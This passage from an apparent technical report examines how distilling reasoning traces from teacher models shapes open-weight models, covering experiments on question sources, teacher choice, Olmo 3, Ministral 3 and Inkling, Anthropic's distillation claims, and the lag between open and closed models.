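The source of the questions made a big difference. When R1 wrote all the traces, training on the best set of code questions gave an average score 17.2 points higher than training on the worst. Whether people or models wrote the questions mattered little. Models trained on the best model-written and best human-written maths questions scored 58.8 and 58.5 on the maths tests. Using the two best sources of code questions worked better than mixing sixteen (41.3 against 36.4). Selecting harder questions,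 or ones that drew long answers from a model, added another 4 to 6 points in maths and code.

Removing wrong answers didn't help. For maths, models trained on a random half of the traces averaged 41.6, while those trained on traces that passed a GPT model's check averaged 40.0. This agrees with s1, where almost half the traces were wrong, and suggests that DeepSeek's filter for correct answers may not have been essential, at least for the students.

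The table shows the most surprising result, the student's scores after training on traces for the maths questions from each of three teacher models.

| Teacher | All eight tests | Maths | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 71.6 | 53.2 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 | 64.8 | 46.7 | 14.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6 | 49.0 | 38.2 | 7.1 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher overall, although R1 scores 8 points higher on GPQA and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. One possible reason is that Alibaba developed both QwQ and the student, and students often learn more from text that is already familiar to them. The experiment can't test this because it didn't include a student from another model family. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a related pattern from pretraining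 experiments. With the student's size and training budget fixed, a better teacher helps at first, but beyond some point further improvements in the teacher make the student worse.

A teacher's strength can still matter. Sky-T1 and Bespoke each tuned a 32B Qwen model on 17,000 traces. Bespoke's model, which learned from R1, scored 20 points higher on AIME than Sky-T1's, which learned from the weaker QwQ-32B-Preview.

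Guha and colleagues then combined the best choices into a set of 1.2 million examples, the fourth in a series of datasets for the same 7B model. AIME 2025 is a useful test because the exam took place in February 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, so its questions can't have been in the pretraining text.

| Traces used to tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 |
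| 17,000 (Bespoke) | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The first two rows qualify the "less is more" idea. Bespoke's 17,000 traces did not change the 7B model's AIME 2024 score, but the 32B model tuned on the same dataset scored 63.3, up from 26.7. A few traces may be enough to bring out a skill that a large base model already has, while a smaller one needs far more. The later datasets also had better questions, and the last one used a different teacher, so the number of traces doesn't explain the whole rise. The base model is the same in every row, though, and training on the data raised its AIME 2025 score from 8.0 to 53.3.

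The final model scored 10.2 on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge, down from 12.7 before tuning. Its reported 20.5-point lead over DeepSeek's own 7B student on GPQA depends on how the test was run. Guha and colleagues measured 33.2 for DeepSeek's student, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1. Using DeepSeek's figure would reduce the lead to under 5 points.

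### Traces against bare answers

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compared training on traces from current commercial models with training on data that contains no working. It tuned the base model Llama-3.2-3B on about 5,000 questions from either GSM8K or MATH and averaged the results over three runs.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
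| Questions with answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash's traces | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's traces | 54.78 | 14.83 |

The untuned score of under 1% almost certainly reflects a format failure rather than a lack of ability, so the rise to 55% overstates the gain in ability. In Wang and Heckel's experiment, a Llama base model of the same size went from near zero to 40.5% on MATH through practice without any teacher's solutions. The base model could therefore do far more mathematics than its untuned score implies, and training on the commercial models' traces brought out less of that ability on MATH than Wang and Heckel's method did.

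The comparison with bare answers is fairer, since both groups of students learned to answer the questions. But its 50-point difference on GSM8K shows the value of written working, whoever writes it. Training on answers alone teaches a model to state the result at once, and a problem with several steps is much harder without intermediate results to build on. Working written by people had also greatly improved LLaMA 13B's GSM8K score in the Camels study. Ren and colleagues' comparison remains the better evidence for the additional benefit of a model's working over a person's.

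On MATH, training on the traces beat training on bare answers by only 1 to 5 points. MATH problems are harder and take more steps, and 5,000 solutions may be too few for a 3B model, much as 17,000 were too few for a 7B model on AIME.

### When a student can't follow the trace

Small students may gain less because they can't carry out the steps they are shown. In September 2026, Li, Guo and colleagues tested this with three Qwen3 models in *Beyond Imitation*. They gave a student the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a correct solution and had it write the rest four times from each opening. The solution's recovery rate for that student is the share of these 12 attempts that end correctly. For example, one success from the shortest opening, three from the middle one and four from the longest give a rate of 8/12, or 67%.

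| Student | All 1,000 solutions | 500 "robust" solutions | 500 "fragile" solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| 4B | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

The 0.6B model often failed to finish a solution even when it was shown the correct reasoning up to that point. The difference in success between robust and fragile solutions was largest with the shortest openings, at 66 points, and fell to 23 points when the model saw three quarters of the text. Hard steps in the middle of a solution therefore seem to be the main obstacle for the smallest model. However, the improvement on fragile solutions is partly a result of how Li and colleagues selected them. They chose solutions on which the 0.6B model had low success, so almost any other model would do better on that half.

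They also compared training on the text of a solution with training on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which is distillation in the older sense. A student scored 8.8 points higher with the probabilities than with the text when the solutions were easy for it to continue, and 15.8 points higher when they were fragile. Closed models normally reveal only the text, which leaves out much that a weak student could use.

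### Why the imitation models of 2023 gained less

Gudibande and colleagues found that training LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers barely improved its benchmark scores. In separate work, training Qwen on R1's reasoning traces greatly improved its scores. These results are compatible because, although both experiments trained a model on a stronger model's outputs, they differed in nearly everything else.

One difference is that the experiments with traces mostly don't try to match a teacher across all kinds of request, as the failed attempts of 2023 did. Three quarters of DeepSeek's examples were about maths or code, and the students improved most in those fields. Gudibande and colleagues had also seen gains when they trained on data for a single task.

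DeepSeek's training data was also more detailed and about thirty times the size of Gudibande and colleagues' largest dataset. In a short answer, much of the training loss can come from the choice of opening words, but a trace of 5,000 tokens consists largely of the steps that lead to the answer. In theory, long traces should be harder to imitate. Song and Zheng explain that, in the worst case, the harm from small copying errors grows with the square of the length, because the student has to continue from its own mistakes. Reasoning traces may be less vulnerable to this because they often include the teacher's mistakes and corrections, which show the student how to recover.

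The base models had also improved. LLaMA 13B solved 14.5% of GSM8K's school problems before tuning, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 70.8% of the harder problems from MATH before training on the traces. The contrast between the 7B and 32B models tuned on Bespoke's data suggests how much the strength of the base model can matter.

Checkable answers made it possible to train R1 by reinforcement learning and to score its students without a judge. They seem to have mattered less for cleaning the training data, since students also learned well from datasets with many wrong answers.

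Style may also have played a different role. Checking a result and trying another approach are habits that recur throughout the training data, so a student may pick them up as easily as LLaMA picked up ChatGPT's lists and confident tone. Unlike those features, these habits lead to more correct answers. The effect of adding "Wait" supports this, since it improved s1's score without giving the model new information. Extra computing without such habits achieved much less. When DeepSeek's researchers had GPT-4o answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

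## What is known about the open-weight models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the experiments so far add one dataset to one finished model, but companies build a model in several stages and can use a stronger model's text at any of them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but most developers don't release the training data, so outsiders depend on what the developers choose to report. The fullest account is *Olmo 3* (2025), by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, who released the data, code and intermediate versions of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

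### Olmo 3 before it becomes an assistant

Olmo 3's main pretraining stage covers almost 6 trillion tokens. The next stage, called midtraining, uses about 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering. The researchers included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining to prepare the model for later tuning. Reasoning traces normally come from other models, so Olmo 3 probably trains on teacher-written text before it counts as a base model.

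The table shows the effect of midtraining and includes Apertus, another fully open family, for comparison. The maths and code scores are averages over several tests.

| Base model | Tokens so far | Maths | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, before midtraining | 5.9 trillion | 23.5 | 19.8 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after midtraining | 6.0 trillion | 59.8 | 31.9 | 66.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B, before midtraining | 5.5 trillion | 48.4 | 29.8 | 71.7 |
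| Olmo 3 32B, after midtraining | 5.7 trillion | 69.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 |
| Apertus 8B | 15 trillion | 29.3 | 19.0 | 65.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 40.6 | 23.0 | 69.3 |

Midtraining added less than 2% more text to the 7B model's training and raised its maths score by 36 points. The model then scored higher in maths and code than the 32B model did before midtraining, but it remained behind on MMLU, which depends more on general knowledge. Each Olmo model has the same size and architecture before and after midtraining, so the gains come from the extra training. The scores don't show how much of the gain is due to the instruction data and traces and how much to the other maths and code in the mix.

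Apertus 70B has more than twice as many parameters as Olmo 3 32B and was trained on more than twice as much text, yet it scored lower on all three measures. The two families differ in architecture as well as data, so this comparison isolates the effect of data less well. Ettinger and colleagues attribute Olmo 3's improvement over their earlier models largely to a greater share of scientific, mathematical and programming text. They also report that this change slightly weakened general knowledge.

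### Scores after each stage of tuning

The researchers then made two kinds of assistant. Olmo 3 Think writes a reasoning trace before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through three stages:

1. Instruction tuning. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples. QwQ-32B wrote most of the traces, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for chat and safety. For Instruct, the researchers removed the traces from examples that had them, and added records of GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 and other OpenAI models using software tools.
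2. Preference training, on pairs of better and worse answers.
3. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. Programs check the answers in maths, code and precise instruction following, and another model, Qwen3 32B, grades the chat answers.

These are the scores of the 32B models. IFBench tests whether answers obey precise instructions, and the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

| Test | Think: tuned | + preferences | + reinforcement learning | Instruct: tuned | + preferences | + reinforcement learning |
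|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

After instruction tuning, the Think model already had 85% of its final AIME score, while the Instruct model had only 14%. Teacher-written data can therefore seem to account for most of a model's final score or very little of it, depending on whether the data includes reasoning traces. On IFBench, all of Think's improvement after instruction tuning came from reinforcement learning, since preference training slightly lowered the score. MMLU scores hardly changed after instruction tuning in either model.

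The base models were evaluated on a largely different set of tests, so these scores show what the later stages added after imitation but can't isolate the effect of imitation on the base model. The experiments on a single base model are still better evidence of that effect.

Training on reasoning traces also helped a model that doesn't write them. The researchers tuned an intermediate 7B version of Instruct on reasoning traces and then on direct answers. Its average over ten tests was 47.8, compared with 44.5 without the traces. The gains were largest in maths, code and science, while the AlpacaEval score rose by only 0.1.

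### When more imitation makes a model worse

Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether an already tuned model could keep learning from a stronger one. They took a 7B Think model that averaged 70.3 on ten tests and tuned it further on answers by Qwen3 32B, which averages 83.2. The 7B model's average fell to 64.5, and its score dropped on every test. The researchers suspect that these answers were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from.

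The same answers helped when the researchers used them differently. They paired each one with an answer by Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model, and trained the student to prefer the stronger model's answer. The method, direct preference optimisation, uses the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(y^+ \mid x)}{P_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(y^- \mid x)}{P_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

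where $y^+$ is the better answer to prompt $x$, $y^-$ is the worse one, $P$ is the model in training, $P_0$ is a copy from before this stage and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Habits that both Qwen models share should therefore matter less than in ordinary tuning, which rewards the student for copying everything in the answer.

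The student's average rose to 72.9, and its AIME 2025 score rose from 58.8 to 66.3. So the stronger model's answers were still useful, but the student could no longer benefit from imitating them. This also suggests that the number of teacher tokens is a poor measure of their value, since the same text harmed the student under one training procedure and helped it under another.

### A teacher during pretraining

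The French company Mistral used a teacher even earlier in training. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all derived from the 24B Mistral Small 3.1. Mistral removed the less important parts of the large model, trained what remained to match the original's probabilities for each next token, and repeated the process for each smaller size. This is distillation in the older sense, which Mistral could use because it owns the teacher. The process took 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3.

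| Base model | MMLU | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24B (teacher) | 81.0 | 79.3 | 55.8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79.4 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 76.1 | 68.1 | 62.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70.7 | 59.2 | 60.1 |

Scores on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, fall steadily as the models get smaller. In mathematics, even the 3B model beat its teacher, so it must have gained something from the training text or procedure that the teacher lacked. Olmo 3 showed a similar pattern, where better data could make up for smaller size in maths but not fully in knowledge.

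During this stage, the students did better with Mistral Small 3.1 as their teacher than with the much more capable Mistral Medium 3, even when the researchers didn't hold computing equal. This may be because the students began as cut-down copies of Mistral Small, so its probabilities were easier for them to match. During instruction tuning, the students did benefit from learning from Medium.

The teacher's own training also mattered. Pretraining the 3B model with an instruction-tuned teacher instead of a base model markedly improved its maths and code scores but hardly changed its knowledge scores. For instruction tuning, a preference-trained version of Mistral Medium was always a substantially better teacher than a version without preference training.

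Ordinary tuning on reasoning traces made the 3B model wordy and repetitive, and some of its answers never ended. Training it to match a teacher's probabilities reduced the problem, which fits the evidence that weak students lose more when they see only the teacher's text. Adding long traces to the chat models' data raised their science and maths scores but also made them ramble and backtrack in ordinary answers, which Mistral's researchers found unnatural in a chat model.

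### Inkling and its teacher

Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines released the open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses 41 billion of them for each token. Thinking Machines pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, then tuned it on data from other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This first tuning took a small fraction of the post-training compute. Most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks and its scores on reasoning tests kept rising throughout.

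Thinking Machines also previewed Inkling-Small, which uses 12 billion parameters per token. It had the same post-training as Inkling, but the company had improved the pretraining data and methods between the two models.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.9 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.4 | 29.7 | 29.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 76.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 |
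| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.3 | 63.8 | 52.7 |
| IFBench | 70.2 | 79.8 | 83.4 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 36.9 | 43.9 | 20.9 |

Inkling scores close to its teacher, Kimi K2.5, on the first three tests and well above it on the others. Imitating Kimi K2.5 is unlikely to have produced that lead, though other teachers contributed data and some of the scores come from different test set-ups. The reinforcement learning is more likely to have produced the lead in the skills it targeted. Thinking Machines doesn't give scores for Inkling without the first tuning, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the teachers' data helped. Even a small amount of data could matter a great deal if it gave the model a way of working that reinforcement learning then improved.

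The comparison with Inkling-Small is rare because the two large models differ in pretraining and size but share a post-training recipe. Better pretraining made up for the smaller size on reasoning and software repair, but not on factual recall, where the smaller model's score was less than half the larger one's.

### Anthropic's claim about three Chinese companies

Moonshot is also one of three Chinese developers named in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic claimed that they had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own models, against its terms of service. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using tools, while some of DeepSeek's requests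 had Claude grade answers, and those grades could serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.

This is a company's claim about its competitors. Anthropic also used it to argue for export controls on chips, contending that Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The statement gives the number of exchanges but no measurement of how much they improved any model.

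Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, tried to judge the effect in Interconnects. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the total for Moonshot and MiniMax at roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's instruction-tuning set had about 20 billion, and Lambert thought it would be reasonable to make such a set ten times larger. He therefore accepted that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training but doubted that it was crucial. Developers still have to work out how to use a teacher's answers, and some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse.

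Lambert considered DeepSeek's share negligible. On his assumptions, it was 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, not far below the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used to tune its small Qwen and Llama students on R1's output. That dataset had a large effect, but on much smaller models with no reasoning training of their own. DeepSeek also used some of its requests to ask for grades or for replies to politically sensitive questions rather than solutions. The similar size therefore doesn't show that Lambert is wrong, but it does show that a dataset's effect is hard to judge from its token count without knowing the student model.

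Later in 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Lambert set out his view more fully in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He argued that a stronger model's answers mainly seed behaviour, during midtraining or instruction tuning, and are most useful when a developer enters a field where its model is weak, such as research-level physics. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning, where another model's answers can't replace the model's own attempts. Lambert concluded that distillation contributes a shrinking share of final performance. He also said that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, and that the makers of OpenThoughts and Olmo had struggled to switch to the strongest models.

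Inkling's training fits this account, since most of its post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, but that doesn't show how much reinforcement learning improved the model. Olmo 3 Think already had most of its final AIME score after imitation training, and reinforcement learning added much less. Olmo's developers had far less computing power than the large companies, so their model may not be typical.

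### How much computing a teacher could save

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked whether training on stronger models' outputs could make up for a disadvantage of that size. It tentatively inferred from three pieces of evidence that such training reduces compute needs several-fold.

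Epoch AI first examined the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. It estimated that, without distillation, matching their scores would take several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Because these estimates differed, Epoch AI looked for evidence that covered a wider range of skills.

Olmo 3 competes with the best open models of its size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so at equal size this means about a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI treats this reduction as an upper limit on the saving from distillation, because Olmo 3's other methods also contributed. Olmo 3 also doesn't fully match its competitors' performance. In the developers' comparison, the final 32B Think model beat Qwen3 32B on 7 of 16 tests and was 10 points behind it on GPQA.

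The last piece of evidence was OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distils from larger ones. Epoch AI thinks, based on their speed, that they may have several times fewer parameters. Yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But votes partly reflect style, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, especially those requiring a lot of knowledge.

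One of these comparisons concerns tokens and another parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute, so Epoch AI's conclusion is cautious. If a rival has ten times as much compute and distillation makes each unit of compute three times as effective, the effective disadvantage falls to about 3.3 times, which is a large benefit but doesn't close the gap. The benefit also depends on access to the best models, which their developers could withhold, and distillation doesn't remove the need for reinforcement learning.

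### The gap to closed models

Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days, using a capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached its score.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
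|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open release. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

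The gap is somewhat different on other measures. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks done after R1's release, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, so the larger gap there may mean that contamination and practice at familiar tests make open models look closer on public benchmarks than they are.

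A lag measured in time also depends on how fast the closed models are improving. An open model that is 30 points behind, for example, has a lag of three months if the best closed score has been rising by 10 points a month, and six months if it has been rising by 5.

Even an accurate estimate of the lag would not show how the open model caught up. Its developer may have trained on a closed model's answers, adopted published methods, found better pretraining data or bought more computing power. Inkling's layers of specialised subnetworks, for instance, largely follow the published design of DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3.1 Pro had almost the same lag at release, although reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning arrived between the two releases. In Interconnects, Lambert credited Kimi K3's strong results to Moonshot's success in scaling up data, algorithms, architecture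 and training environments.

Moonshot would have had time to train Kimi K3.1 Pro on some answers from Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days earlier. Lambert argued that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3 as a teacher, but post-training can be quick once the methods are in place. Olmo 3 32B needed about 9 days of post-training after about 47 days of pretraining, and Anthropic claims that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within a day of its release. The release dates can't show whether Moonshot used Claude Fable 5.1's answers, or whether doing so would have made a difference.
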